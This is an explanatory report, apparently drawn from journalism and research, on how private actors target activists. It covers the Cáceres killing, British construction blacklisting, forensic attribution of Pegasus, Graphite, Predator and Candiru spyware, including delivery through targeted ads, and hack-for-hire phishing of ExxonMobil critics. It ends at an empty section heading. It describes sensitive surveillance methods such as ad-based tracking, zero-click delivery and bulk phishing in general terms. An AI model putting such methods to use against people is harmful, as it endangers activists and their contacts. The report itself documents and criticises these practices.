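# Cheap autonomy and the targeting of activists and organizers by private actors

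## Who the private actors are and what it costs to target a person

Private actors have long used surveillance, hacking, harassment and violence against activists, union organizers and other people in civil society. They include companies, hired investigators, armed groups and individuals outside the state, whether they act for their own ends, for a paying client or as a supplier to a government. Targeting means setting out to identify, follow or harm a particular person, which used to take a great deal of human time and skill. Cheap autonomy means low-cost software or machines that do some of this work. The question is how far it has lowered the price of targeting someone, and which technical and legal measures have raised it again.

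The killing of Berta Cáceres in Honduras is a well-documented case of targeting carried out by people. Cáceres, an Indigenous Lenca leader, opposed the Agua Zarca dam, a project of Desarrollos Energéticos S.A. (DESA). Gunmen killed her at home on 2 March 2016. In January 2026 a panel of independent experts, working under an agreement between the Honduran state, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights and two civil-society groups, published its findings. DESA's drivers and other junior employees carried cash to people including informants inside the groups opposing the dam, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Independent Expert Report on Honduras Dam Links Human Rights Violations* (2026), and phone records connect the gunmen to senior company officers and government officials. In the 48 hours after the murder, DESA employees cashed three cheques for a total of 500,000 lempiras,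 about $22,000 at the time. That sum matches the payment one gunman confessed to, according to Agencia Presentes' *Berta Cáceres* (2026). The panel also concluded, in a passage quoted by the human-rights observers of PBI Honduras (2026), that diverted development-bank loans had paid for the killing and for earlier surveillance and armed raids.

These findings come from an expert panel, not a court. Honduran courts have convicted the people who carried out the murder. Mary Lawlor, the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights defenders, wrote in *Honduras debe implementar recomendaciones del Grupo de Expertos* (2026) that the authorities have not properly investigated those who planned and financed it.

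### Client, vendor, broker, operator

These cases involve up to four roles, and one person or firm can hold several. The client pays to have someone targeted. The vendor sells a tool, such as spyware or a drone. The broker sells data about people. The operator carries out the work, such as following a car, sending a deceptive message or firing a gun. In the panel's account of the Cáceres case, the client was a company and the operators were informants and gunmen.

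The client is not always a company:

- A state is the client in most known spyware cases. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the phone spyware Pegasus, says that it sells only to governments.
- A company is the alleged client in the US case against the Israeli private investigator Amit Forlit, which concerns hack-for-hire, the breaking into accounts or devices as a paid service.
- Employers were the clients of the Consulting Association, a British blacklisting service.
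- An armed group was the client of a hacker who helped the Sinaloa drug cartel to find and kill FBI informants in Mexico in 2018, according to Reuters' *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025). Those targets were informants, not activists.

Many firms can also share the vendor's role. In *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, Messieh (2024) mapped the connections between 435 entities in the spyware market across 42 countries.

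A sale to a state is weak evidence about what a company can buy, so the client's identity matters. A firm that sells phone spyware to a police force is a private actor, but the police choose the target. *Democratizing Harm* (Kreps, 2021) defines nonstate actors as those with no direct tie to a government. This definition includes both corporations and lone hackers, but it is a poor fit for firms that supply governments.

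### Identify, locate, reach

Targeting has three steps. The first is identifying the person, which costs nothing for a public figure like Cáceres. It may be most of the work when the target is the author of an anonymous account or a worker who has quietly begun to organize a warehouse. Deanonymization means finding the real identity behind a pseudonymous account or an unnamed record.

To locate someone is to learn where they live, what their routine is or where they are now. Data brokers, companies that collect personal data about people they have no direct dealings with, sell much of this information. Some run people-search sites, which sell home addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names to anyone. Advertising is another source. When an app has an advertising slot to fill, an automatic auction called real-time bidding sends data about the viewer to many bidders at once, including those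 that lose. The data usually include the phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets advertisers recognize the same phone across apps, and often the phone's position. Anyone who stores the data can trace one phone's movements over weeks, and a phone's overnight location is usually its owner's home.

Reaching someone means getting a message, an infection, a machine or a person to them. Spear phishing uses a deceptive message written for one person to obtain a password or a click. Mercenary spyware is commercial software that secretly takes over a phone and reads its contents. A one-click attack works only if the phone's owner opens a link, while a zero-click attack requires no action from owners, so being careful does not protect them.

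The cartel case included all three steps, with little sign of automation. According to KTVZ's report on a US Justice Department audit, the hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI attaché. The hacker then used the attaché's call records and phone location data, along with the city's surveillance cameras, to identify people the attaché met. The cartel intimidated some potential sources and witnesses and killed others.

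Autonomy comes in degrees, and it can differ from step to step. Under remote control, a person steers throughout. A machine with a preset task follows its instructions without further help, like the surveillance drones Kreps describes, which fly a programmed route. In a middle arrangement, software identifies the target or aims, and a person decides whether to act. Kreps's example is a state operation, the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, apparently by Israel. Facial recognition identified him and software corrected for the signal delay, but a person far away fired the gun. The most autonomous software chooses the next step itself, as an AI agent does. An agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. Given a name, it can search the web, read the results, decide which of three people with that name is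 the right one, and then look for an address.

A tool can be cheap without being autonomous. A manually flown hobby drone, for example, costs little but still takes up its pilot's time. A software agent that compiles addresses overnight saves the hours of work that used to limit how many people anyone could look up.

### A simple cost model

One formula relates these steps to the measures against them:

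**Cost per successful targeting = (cost to identify + cost to locate + cost to reach + chance of punishment × penalty) ÷ chance of success**

The top line is the expected cost of one attempt. Dividing it by the chance of success gives the expected total cost of trying until one attempt works. If one in ten attempts succeeds, the buyer pays for ten on average. A control is any technical or legal measure to prevent, expose or punish targeting, and each type mainly affects one term in the formula.

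| Term | Controls that act on it |
|---|---|
| Cost to identify | Limits on face search; refusals by AI models to unmask people |
| Cost to locate | Deletion of brokers' records; limits on the sale of location data |
| Cost to reach | Security updates that close off cheap ways into a phone; restrictions on spyware sales |
| Chance of punishment × penalty | Forensic exposure, lawsuits, fines, sanctions, prison |
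| Chance of success | Stricter phone settings; warnings to targets; flight limits in drone software |

The model is a reading aid with no measured values, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose an investigator charges $10,000 per attempt and succeeds half the time, for an average cost of $20,000 per success. Software that costs $100 per attempt and works once in fifty tries averages $5,000 per success, so a much less reliable tool can still be cheaper. If every attempt also carries a 1% chance of a $1 million penalty, the cost per success rises to $40,000 for the investigator and $505,000 for the software, which needs far more attempts. Penalties could therefore raise costs most for the cheapest methods, but only if someone detects the failed attempts.

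The formula makes three important simplifications. It includes the cost of every step again after a failure, although an address, once found, can be reused. It leaves out the cost of building a tool or database that many clients share. It also assumes the penalty falls on whoever pays for the attack, although the operator is often the one who gets caught.

Estimates exist for the cost of locating someone, but they concern the police. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what US federal agents would spend to follow one vehicle for 28 days. Using five cars with one agent each, enough to avoid detection, would cost $275 an hour, or $184,800 in total. A GPS device would cost $240, or $0.36 an hour, nearly all of it for the agents' time to fit and remove the device. Location data from the cheapest phone carrier would cost $30, or $0.04 an hour.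 These figures exclude equipment and the time needed to analyze the results.

Bankston and Soltani argued that high cost had protected privacy where no statute did, so courts should treat a tenfold fall in cost as a sign that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. Their rule interprets the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the US government but not companies or private investigators. Private clients still benefit from the lower cost, because wages made up most of the old price and they no longer need to hire a team to follow someone. However, a private client cannot order records from a phone carrier at the police rate, and has to find another seller or someone to steal them.

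It is unclear whether AI has brought a further fall of this size. Harrison and Wisniak (2026) argue in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* that it lets states monitor and profile critics abroad "often at lower cost and with greater precision", but they give no prices, and their subject is governments.

### The price when people did the work

Employers paid to have workers targeted long before these tools existed, but it took a lot of labor. The Pinkerton National Detective Agency, which Allan Pinkerton founded in Chicago around 1850, supplied American companies with infiltrators and armed guards. In the 1870s one of its skilled agents, James McParland, lived under a false name for more than two years among Irish miners in Pennsylvania. He was gathering evidence against the Molly Maguires, a secret society that the agency's railroad client blamed for violence in the coalfields. In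 1892 Carnegie Steel brought in about 300 Pinkerton men against the strikers at its Homestead works.

British construction firms later targeted workers much more cheaply, using paper files. The Economic League, an organization dating from 1919 that opposed what its members saw as subversion, held files on workers until it disbanded in 1993. The Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013) describes how construction companies then continued their part of the work as the Consulting Association, under Ian Kerr, a former League employee. Sir Robert McAlpine Ltd lent the new body £10,000 to buy the League's construction files and put up another £10,000 for its start-up costs.

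A firm that was hiring faxed Kerr a list of applicants. Kerr compared the names with a card index and telephoned back. If a name matched, Kerr told the firm's personnel clerk only that everyone else was clear, and passed on the contents of the card to a single senior contact. The firms supplied much of the information on the cards, and Kerr added to it from left-wing magazines and radical bookshops. One card read "ex-shop steward, definite problems", according to the law firm Hunton's *ICO Dawn Raid Uncovers Covert Database of Construction Workers*. The committee judged many entries to be little more than gossip.

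The index listed 3,213 workers, according to the UK Parliament's *Committee continues to hear evidence on Blacklisting in Employment* (2013) and Hunton's account; the committee's report rounds this to 3,200. More than 40 firms used the index. Kerr told the committee that the annual subscription was £3,500 at first and that checking a name cost between £1.00 and £2.20 over the association's life. Hunton also gives £2.20 as the latest price per name, but puts the subscription at £3,000 a year; it may have changed. The construction company Skanska estimated from its invoices that it made about 66,000 checks. It and its predecessors spent more than £200,000 on the service, or roughly £3 a check including the subscription.

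Because dozens of firms had pooled their files, a clerk could check one more applicant in a few moments. The job application supplied the name, and a firm could target the worker by not hiring them, without having to find their home.

The penalty was small as well. After the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, raided the association in February 2009, a court fined Kerr £5,000, which Sir Robert McAlpine Ltd paid for him. The court heard that 44 companies had paid Kerr's agency about £500,000 over the previous five years, according to the workplace-safety magazine Hazards, so the fine was about 1% of what they had paid. Fourteen firms received notices ordering them to stop using the list. One worker, Dave Smith, took the construction company Carillion to an employment tribunal. Carillion accepted that he had been on the blacklist, but he lost because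 a subcontractor had employed him. Parliament did not specifically ban blacklists until 2010, after the association had closed.

### What the evidence can show

Forensic examination of a phone can show that it was infected, and often with which product, but seldom who ordered the infection. Court records are better for identifying the client because they may contain invoices and messages that tie the client to an operator, although an indictment is still an accusation. Employers' internal documents show what managers wanted to know about organizers and how they tried to find out, but rarely what happened to a given worker afterwards.

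A test purchase from a data broker proves that a buyer could follow someone, but not that anyone did. Experiments with AI systems can similarly measure cost and accuracy, but only under controlled conditions, with volunteers or public figures in place of real victims. AI companies' reports of misuse concern real victims, but they cover only what a company detected on its own service and chose to publish. Lists of drone attacks depend on what officials and journalists noticed. Follow-up studies of a new law or sanction can record a change, but targeting may have moved to where it goes unnoticed.

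Apart from the experiments and test purchases, this evidence comes from discovered cases, which are not a random sample. A case is more likely to be discovered if the target can get a laboratory to examine their phone, the operation goes wrong, or the scheme has many participants. In the Cáceres case, the trail included drivers, bank clerks, telephone calls and a gunman's confession. An operator who works alone with software has fewer accomplices who could confess, though the companies that supply the software may keep logs. Cheap autonomy could therefore make cases harder or easier to find, and a rise in known cases may reflect more targeting or better detection.

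The British blacklist came to light largely by luck. The regulator had earlier been unable to act against the Economic League, an official explained in the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Minutes of Evidence*, because data-protection law then covered only electronic records and the League deliberately kept its own on paper. A 2008 *Guardian* article supplied the first usable leads, and phone records then led the ICO to Kerr's office, fifteen years after the association began. Workers who suspected a blacklist had no way to prove it. After the raid, 2,400 people telephoned the ICO, which positively matched 198 of them to a file.

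In 2013 the ICO told affected workers that its investigation had found no evidence of other blacklists (ICO 2013). Its officers had taken 5% to 10% of the papers in the office they searched, because their warrant covered only construction workers. Kerr told the committee that the rest had included files on environmental activists, but those files no longer exist.

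## What forensic examination of phones shows about spyware

Phone spyware leaves better technical evidence than most methods of targeting, because an infected phone can keep traces of the attack and the attacker needs servers that outsiders can sometimes find. Investigators have used this evidence to show that commercial spyware was used against activists, human-rights workers and journalists in several countries, but they have seldom shown who ordered the attacks.

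Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Amnesty International's Security Lab do much of the forensic work on phones for civil society. Local groups such as the SHARE Foundation in Serbia work with them on cases. Apple, Google and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, also look for attacks on their users.

### How spyware gets into a phone

A phone's defenses normally stop one program from reading another's data. To get past them, a spyware vendor needs an exploit, which is code that uses a weakness in the phone's software. The most valuable weaknesses are zero-days, which the software's maker has not fixed because it does not yet know about them. One exploit is rarely enough, so vendors combine several into a chain. According to Google's *Buying Spying* (2024), vendors sell government customers a package that includes the exploit chain, the spyware, and the servers that control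 the spyware and collect the data it sends back.

The Mexico City human-rights organization Centro Prodh has experienced both one-click and zero-click attacks. Its director, Santiago Aguirre, found two text messages on his phone with links that installed NSO Group's Pegasus. One sender claimed to have a brother under arrest for protesting, and the other posed as one of Aguirre's students, so whoever wrote the messages had to know something about his life. Later, in 2022, Pegasus infected the phones of Aguirre and a colleague, María Luisa Aguilar Rodríguez, through a zero-click exploit, which requires no such knowledge because the target doesn't have to do anything. Both believe the hacking was related to their work on the case of 43 students who disappeared in 2014.

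Once Pegasus is on a phone, its operator can do anything the owner can do, according to Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026). The operator can see notes, pictures and even encrypted messages, because encryption protects messages in transit between phones but not on the screen where the owner reads them. The operator can also secretly turn on the microphone and camera. Google says spyware customers also want passwords, emails, location and phone calls.

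The harm extends to everyone the target talks to. Carlos Dada, director of the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, told Google that the outlet lost all its sources the day it reported that Pegasus had infected its journalists' phones.

Exploits are expensive. A reliable one for Google's Chrome browser costs $100,000 to $300,000, according to Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running*. In 2019 the exploit broker Zerodium offered millions of dollars for a complete zero-click chain against iPhones or Android phones. A vendor can spread this cost over many customers and targets, so attacking one more phone may cost little until someone discovers the exploit and the phone's maker fixes the flaw. But each attack also raises the risk of discovery, which is a reason to attack fewer phones.

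Spyware vendors account for a large share of known zero-day attacks. By Google's count, they were behind at least 35 of the 72 zero-days known to have been used against its products between mid-2014 and early 2024. One vendor, the Intellexa consortium, was behind at least 15 of the 70 zero-days that Google's analysts have documented since 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*.

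### How investigators recognize an infection

Many recent cases begin with a warning from a technology company. Apple sends threat notifications to people it believes were targeted with mercenary spyware, and WhatsApp has sent similar messages. A warning is good evidence of targeting, but it does not show whether the attack succeeded or who was behind it.

Investigators copy a phone's logs and other leftover files and compare them with traces from earlier infections. A match can identify the spyware product and sometimes the dates of infection. A clean result is weaker evidence, because spyware can delete its traces and phones overwrite old logs. Laboratories often keep the exact traces secret so that vendors cannot learn what to erase, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the laboratories' conclusions.

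Investigators can also trace spyware through the servers that receive the data it collects. A vendor tends to set up its servers in the same distinctive way, so investigators can search the internet for others that match. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) started from a tip and mapped servers that it attributes to Graphite, the spyware of the Israeli firm Paragon Solutions. It identified suspected deployments in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore, and Citizen Lab shared the analysis with Meta. WhatsApp then found and blocked a Paragon zero-click attack and later notified more than 90 people it believed to be targets.

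In these reports, "high confidence" is the researchers' own judgment of their evidence, not a measured error rate or a legal standard. Rijo makes this point about one of Citizen Lab's attributions in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (2026). The claims described this way also differ in strength. Citizen Lab has high confidence that Pegasus infected a particular student's phone. It also calls Apple's warnings "high-confidence indicators of targeting", which is a weaker claim because targeting may fail. Neither claim is about who the customer was.

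### Cases in Serbia, Italy, Pakistan and Mexico

The best-known cases vary in how much investigators could establish. The table includes the attack on Al Jazeera, which reached its targets through advertising.

| Target | Spyware and date of attack | What the evidence shows | Who ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian student activist | Pegasus, December 2025 to January 2026 | Infection, with high confidence | Not established |
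| Rector of Belgrade University | Pegasus, 2026 | Infection, with high confidence | Not established |
| Members of Mediterranea, Italy | Graphite, known since early 2025 | Warnings from WhatsApp and traces on phones | Italian intelligence services, according to a parliamentary committee |
| Human-rights lawyer from Balochistan, Pakistan | Predator, 2025 | An attempt | Not established |
| Mexican soda-tax campaigners | Pegasus, 2016 | Text messages with links to NSO servers | Not established |
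| Al Jazeera | Candiru's spyware, 2024 and 2025 | At least 45 devices targeted, an unstated number infected | Not established |

The Serbian targets belong to or support a student-led movement that grew out of protests over a deadly roof collapse at Novi Sad railway station in November 2024. One student activist received a warning from Apple, and Citizen Lab found that a zero-click attack through iMessage had put Pegasus on the activist's phone. Citizen Lab published the finding on 2 September 2026 at the student's request, without naming them. Apple has since fixed the flaw. Citizen Lab does not rule out further infections of the same phone.

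On 19 October, Citizen Lab reported a second case, in which Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the university's rector and a prominent supporter of the students (*Targeting Democracy*, 2026). Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor, had received a warning from Apple, but Citizen Lab reported no infection in his case.

SHARE counted at least 14 people targeted in 2026, including students, activists and opposition politicians, and noted that the attacks came in the run-up to local elections on 29 March. Citizen Lab describes the spyware as part of "broader state repression". The choice of targets and the timing make that description plausible, but the traces on the phones do not show who operated Pegasus.

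A different spyware found in the same wave, NoviSpy, was easier to attribute. Starks reported in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (2026) that Amnesty had confirmed a new version of it on two devices. One infection followed a police interview during which officers took a student's phone away. SHARE and Amnesty both concluded that the Serbian authorities were probably responsible. They could do so because someone had physical access to the phone, whereas a zero-click attack can be launched from anywhere.

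In Italy, a parliamentary inquiry identified who had used spyware against two activists, which forensic examination of phones could not do. Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia belong to Mediterranea Saving Humans, a group that rescues migrants at sea. Both were among the people WhatsApp warned in early 2025, and Citizen Lab found traces of Graphite on Android phones from the Italian cases. In June 2025 the Italian parliament's intelligence-oversight committee reported that the country's intelligence services had used Graphite against the two men, with legal authorization. The committee found no evidence that the services had targeted Francesco Cancellato, a journalist who had received the same warning. So even when a state acknowledges being a customer, it may remain unclear who targeted some of the people.

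There is less evidence in the case from Balochistan, a province of Pakistan, where a human-rights lawyer received a WhatsApp message with a suspicious link from an unknown number. Amnesty called it a "Predator attack attempt" based on how the link and the server behind it behaved, according to OffSeq's *Intellexa Leaks Reveal Zero-Days and Ads-Based Vector for Predator Spyware Delivery*, but did not report an infection. Predator, Intellexa's main product, has traditionally relied on one-click attacks like this one. Amnesty said it was the first time anyone had targeted a member of Pakistani civil society with Predator.

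Of these cases, an older one from Mexico comes closest to commercial targeting. In 2016 Simón Barquera, a scientist at Mexico's National Institute of Public Health, and two campaigners, Alejandro Calvillo and Luis Encarnación, were supporting a higher tax on sugary drinks, which the soft-drink industry opposed. That summer all three received alarming text messages with links, including one that falsely told Barquera his daughter had been in a serious accident. Citizen Lab reported in February 2017 that the links led to servers it had already tied to NSO's spyware.

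NSO had sold Pegasus to Mexican government agencies, but the campaigners' obvious opponents were companies. No one has shown which agency sent the messages, or that a company asked for them. An official might have sent them as a favor, for a bribe, or because the government saw the campaigners as a nuisance. A private interest might therefore be able to benefit from such spyware without buying it.

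### Spyware delivered through advertising

Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection*, published on 15 October 2026, contains the first public confirmation that anyone has delivered zero-click mercenary spyware through targeted ads. The target did not have to receive a message or click anything. Confiant, a New York advertising-security company, published a parallel investigation the same day.

Discover-Tech, an Israeli company founded in 2020, presents itself as an ordinary buyer of advertising, but Citizen Lab found no evidence that it did any legitimate advertising business. According to Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026), Discover-Tech links the advertising market to spyware companies and to "states undertaking targeted espionage".

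The method uses two normal features of online advertising. Real-time bidding sends out data that let a buyer bid to show an ad to one particular person, and the ad can contain code that runs as soon as it appears. Kaňuchová explains in *Inside the Spyware Pipeline Hidden in Online Advertising* (2026) that customers of Discover-Tech's platform, Controlium, could select someone by advertising identifier, browser cookie or IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection).

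When one of Discover-Tech's ads appeared, it contacted the company's server, which checked whether the viewer was a target. Most viewers were not, and received an empty response. If the viewer was a target, the server returned more code, and the device then contacted a server belonging to Candiru, an Israeli-founded spyware vendor that now operates as Integrity Labs. That server checked the device before any infection. The ad exchanges never handled the malicious code, so they had little chance of spotting it. The arrangement also kept the valuable exploit away from almost everyone who saw the ads.

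Al Jazeera, the Qatar-based news network, gave the researchers its network logs, which repeatedly recorded contact with Discover-Tech, then with Candiru's checking server, then with a server that controls the spyware. The researchers also recovered a Windows program file from a compromised device, so the attacks reached computers as well as phones. The file contained server addresses that matched their fingerprint for Candiru. They also compared the spyware with a Candiru attack they had captured in 2021.

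Much of the remaining evidence came from Discover-Tech's own mistakes. The company had published the source code of Controlium's user interface on the login page, which let the researchers reconstruct what a customer would see. It had also left nearly four billion bidding records on a server that anyone could read.

Rijo separates these direct findings from the laboratory's inferences that spyware delivery was the company's main purpose, and that particular Controlium accounts belonged to Candiru and two other firms, Bindecy and Intelos. If the inferences are correct, the immediate customers were private companies that supply states. None of the four companies answered the laboratory's questions by its deadline.

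#### How many people the ads affected

News reports differ on whether the spyware infected 45 devices or only targeted them. CBC News, quoted in Heer's *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (2026), reported that all 45 were infected. The headline of the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) refers only to targeting. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) states that 45 is not a count of confirmed infections. The cautious reading is that the attackers targeted at least 45 devices in 2024 and 2025 and infected some of them. Al Jazeera called the spying an attack on press freedom, according to ABC Color's *Al Jazeera tilda de "atentado" contra la libertad de prensa el espionaje* (2026).

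Between March and June 2026, Discover-Tech bid on about 3.77 billion ad slots and won roughly 442 million, or about 12%. The ads, often for ordinary products such as phones or earpods, ran on more than 120,000 websites and in 75,000 apps, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say* (2026). They could be used to identify and track the people who saw them, and were sometimes used to try to extract a phone number.

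Confiant put the volume at 10 million or more ads a day, while Citizen Lab's figures imply about 3.6 million. The two groups may have measured different periods or parts of the business. Confiant also found that the ads it could tie to Candiru were a tiny fraction of the total, so as far as anyone can tell, spyware affected very few of the vast number of people who were tracked.

Later reporting suggests that the company was interested in particular groups. TrendAI, a security firm, found that one bidder won 12.9% of the ads shown to users of the satellite internet service Starlink, against a baseline of 2.6%. TrendAI did not name the bidder, but six sources told Reuters that it was Discover-Tech, according to Rijo's *Alleged spy firm won ad auctions for Starlink users in 105 countries* (2026). A share five times the baseline suggests that the bidder deliberately selected Starlink users,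 but it is not evidence that anyone infected their devices.

Google and the advertising industry body IAB Europe listed Discover-Tech as an approved company from 2020 until October 2026. According to Kaňuchová, companies on such lists mostly vouch for themselves. Discover-Tech could therefore buy ads through the same exchanges as ordinary advertisers for almost six years, and a spyware veteran sat on its board for most of that time.

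#### Intellexa's Aladdin

Malicious ads and zero-click attacks both existed before 2026. *Lessons Learned From 'AdFection' and What To Do Next* (Budington and Klosowski, 2026) describes combining them with the advertising industry's own targeting as new. Intellexa had already planned something similar. In late 2025 the news outlets Inside Story and Haaretz, with the WAV Research Collective, published an investigation based on leaked company files. Amnesty analyzed the material and described a system called Aladdin, in which viewing an ad was enough to infect a phone. The system selected people by IP address or advertising identifier, according to CyberInsider's *Intellexa Predator spyware infects phones via ads and 2G exploits*.

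The two cases use very similar methods, but the evidence differs in kind. The Aladdin documents show what a vendor had designed and was presenting to customers. The paper trail includes a 2022 invoice for a proof of concept, and Vögele (2025), in *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*, identified two advertising firms that may be connected to the system. None of this evidence identifies a victim. For AdFection, there are logs and a spyware sample from a real target, but less evidence of what Candiru promised its customers.

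Some people had ties to both Discover-Tech and Intellexa. Eric Banoun, who sat on Discover-Tech's board from 2020 to 2025, had earlier co-founded Senpai Technologies, a company in Intellexa's network. One of Discover-Tech's shareholders was a company with links to Sara Hamou, who managed Intellexa's corporate structure. A Greek court has since convicted Hamou, pending appeal. These ties suggest that knowledge of the method could move easily from one firm to another, though they do not show that Discover-Tech ran Aladdin.

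### What the traces can prove

Forensics is best at identifying the tool. An investigator can often match the traces on a device, the design of the servers and the behavior of the exploit to one product, and these lines of evidence are partly independent. But all of these matches depend on earlier attributions. If Citizen Lab had been wrong about Candiru in 2021, the error would carry over to the Al Jazeera case. Such an error seems unlikely, since Confiant also tied some of the ads to Candiru.

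The customer is much harder to identify. Pegasus infected the phone of Galina Timchenko, head of the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, in February 2023, and a year later it was still unclear which country was responsible. Dada and 14 colleagues at El Faro sued NSO partly to force it to name the state that had targeted them, which examining their phones had not revealed. A server's apparent location may suggest a country, but an agency can target people abroad, and several agencies in one country may have the same spyware.

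When investigators know who the customer is, they usually learned it from sources other than the phone. In Italy, a parliamentary committee had access to the intelligence services. Researchers traced Intellexa's products through import and export records, including at least one delivery straight to an end user, according to Recorded Future's *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*. Leaked files also helped.

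Forensic examinations give very little indication of the total number of victims. At El Faro, one reporter noticed her phone overheating and apps opening on their own, and an examination found traces of Pegasus. Checks of other staff phones brought the total to 22 people, and one reporter's infections lasted 269 days. If she had ignored the odd behavior, the count might have stayed at zero. WhatsApp's figure of more than 90 is broader because the company could look across its own service, but it covers only one vendor's attack through one app. SHARE's 14 Serbian cases are only those it could document.

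SHARE called the 2026 attacks the largest wave yet documented in Serbia. That could reflect more warnings from Apple, or more people who knew where to have their phones examined, rather than more attacks.

### Private buyers and the role of AI

None of these cases shows a private client buying mercenary phone spyware. Vendors such as NSO and Paragon say they sell only to vetted governments. NSO also says that its product is meant for fighting terrorism and crime, and that it stops any abuse it discovers.

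What investigators know about spyware customers mostly suggests that they are governments. Google was tracking about 40 vendors in early 2024 and described their customers as governments. It concluded with high confidence that Intellexa had sold one set of exploits to at least eight governments, including those of Egypt, Greece and Serbia. Infosecurity Magazine writes that Intellexa sells "to the highest bidders", but it identifies the clients it describes only by country and names no private buyer.

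Forensics rarely reveals the customer, so the lack of a confirmed sale to a private buyer is weak evidence that none has taken place. A large company or a drug cartel could afford an exploit that costs a few hundred thousand dollars, but it would also need a vendor willing to risk its export license and government contracts.

Vendors' claim that they stop abuse is harder to accept. Centro Prodh's staff found Pegasus on their phones in 2022, five years after the first infections there became public. Vendors may also be able to see more than they admit. According to Amnesty, the leaked Intellexa material indicated that the company kept direct access to its customers' live surveillance systems. That finding concerns only Intellexa, but a vendor with such access could hardly claim not to know whom its customers were targeting.

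The published accounts of these cases describe no role for AI. Conventional software automates much of the work. In AdFection, a customer chose the target, and a server then compared each viewer with a list. This preset task is repeated millions of times and needs no judgment from the machine. Even before language models were in wide use, spyware had made reading a distant person's messages far cheaper than sending someone to follow them and steal their papers.

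Exploits are a major expense, so AI that found new flaws cheaply could still make this kind of spyware affordable for more vendors and buyers. It could also help phone makers find the same flaws first. Language models could write the personal messages that one-click attacks need, or search months of stolen recordings for the few minutes that matter to a client. Nothing found on the phones in Serbia, Italy or Mexico, or in Al Jazeera's logs, shows that a vendor or customer had used AI for any of this.

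## What court records show about hacking for private clients

Hack-for-hire firms can give a private client access to an opponent's email without mercenary spyware, by tricking the opponent into typing a password on a fake login page. The most detailed public record of this comes from US criminal cases against two Israeli private investigators, Aviram Azari and Amit Forlit. Both cases involve attacks on environmentalists who wanted to hold the oil company ExxonMobil accountable for climate change. Azari pleaded guilty and went to prison. Forlit has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and no court has established who paid for the hacking.

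### From the client to the hacker

Clients seldom deal with hackers directly. A company may hire a law or lobbying firm, which hires a private investigator, who pays a hacking contractor, often in another country. Citizen Lab's *Dark Basin* (2020) notes that such layers give clients "a degree of deniability and distance".

A US prosecutor's affidavit describes such a chain in Forlit's case, according to *Private eye accused of hacking American climate activists loses UK extradition fight* (Copley and Newlove, 2025). A Washington lobbying firm allegedly picked out people and organizations it wanted to discredit on behalf of a Texas oil company. Forlit or an associate allegedly gave Azari lists of those people or their accounts, and Azari hired the hackers. The lobbying firm then allegedly shared private documents, "likely obtained through the successful hacking", with the oil company. The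 documents soon appeared in news reports, which the company cited in court.

Stolen documents become more useful once a newspaper has published them, because a company can then quote the article without explaining how anyone got the originals.

### How Citizen Lab found the hackers

The investigation began in 2017, when a journalist who had received phishing emails asked Citizen Lab for help. The links in the emails went through a URL shortener, which replaces a long web address with a short one. The hackers ran their own shorteners, which assigned codes in sequence, so the researchers could try each code and see where it led. Over 16 months they found 28 shorteners and 27,591 different web addresses, all leading to phishing pages. Many of the addresses contained the intended victim's email address.

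The hackers, whom Citizen Lab named Dark Basin, had in effect published their target list. It covered thousands of people and hundreds of institutions on six continents. Citizen Lab first suspected that a state was behind the hacking, but the targets were too varied, and often all on one side of a lawsuit, a business deal or a political issue. They included investors and reporters looking into the German payments company Wirecard, American groups campaigning for net neutrality, and private individuals who seemed to be going through divorces.

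Citizen Lab linked Dark Basin with high confidence to BellTroX InfoTech Services, a company in India. As in the Discover-Tech advertising case, much of the evidence came from the operators' carelessness. BellTroX employees had tested the group's link shorteners with personal documents, including a CV, and one had posted a screenshot of a phishing page that showed a web address tied to the group. The phishing emails were also sent during Indian working hours.

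One large group of targets belonged to #ExxonKnew, a campaign arguing that Exxon had hidden for decades what it knew about climate change. Kert Davies, founder of the Climate Investigations Center, received his first suspicious message in early 2016. It looked like a Facebook notification and read "Kert, you have 5 poke", according to *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked* (Beaumont, 2026). Davies clicked on some of the links before he realized what they were.

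Later messages were better, with some appearing to come from colleagues or lawyers and others looking like Google News alerts about Exxon. Davies eventually received more than 80 messages, including one offering a file named "ExxonMobil (confidential).docx" (Beaumont, 2026, *US Trial Could Reveal Who Paid Hackers To Target Exxon Climate Critics*). The hackers also wrote to campaigners' relatives, including at least one target's minor child.

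The hackers made up for weak messages by sending many of them. Some targets received more than a hundred, and when a whole network of colleagues gets that many, someone is likely to fall for one. At the Conservation Law Foundation, which has sued Exxon, the phishing fooled the president and at least 24 staff members, according to E&E News.

The hackers knew the campaign's hierarchy and which subjects would interest each person. Citizen Lab concluded that someone had probably given them detailed instructions. The hackers could have learned some of what they knew from mailboxes they had already broken into, since they used at least one stolen internal email as bait. Citizen Lab did not name a client and said it had no strong evidence of who had commissioned the attacks.

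### How the documents reached newspapers and courts

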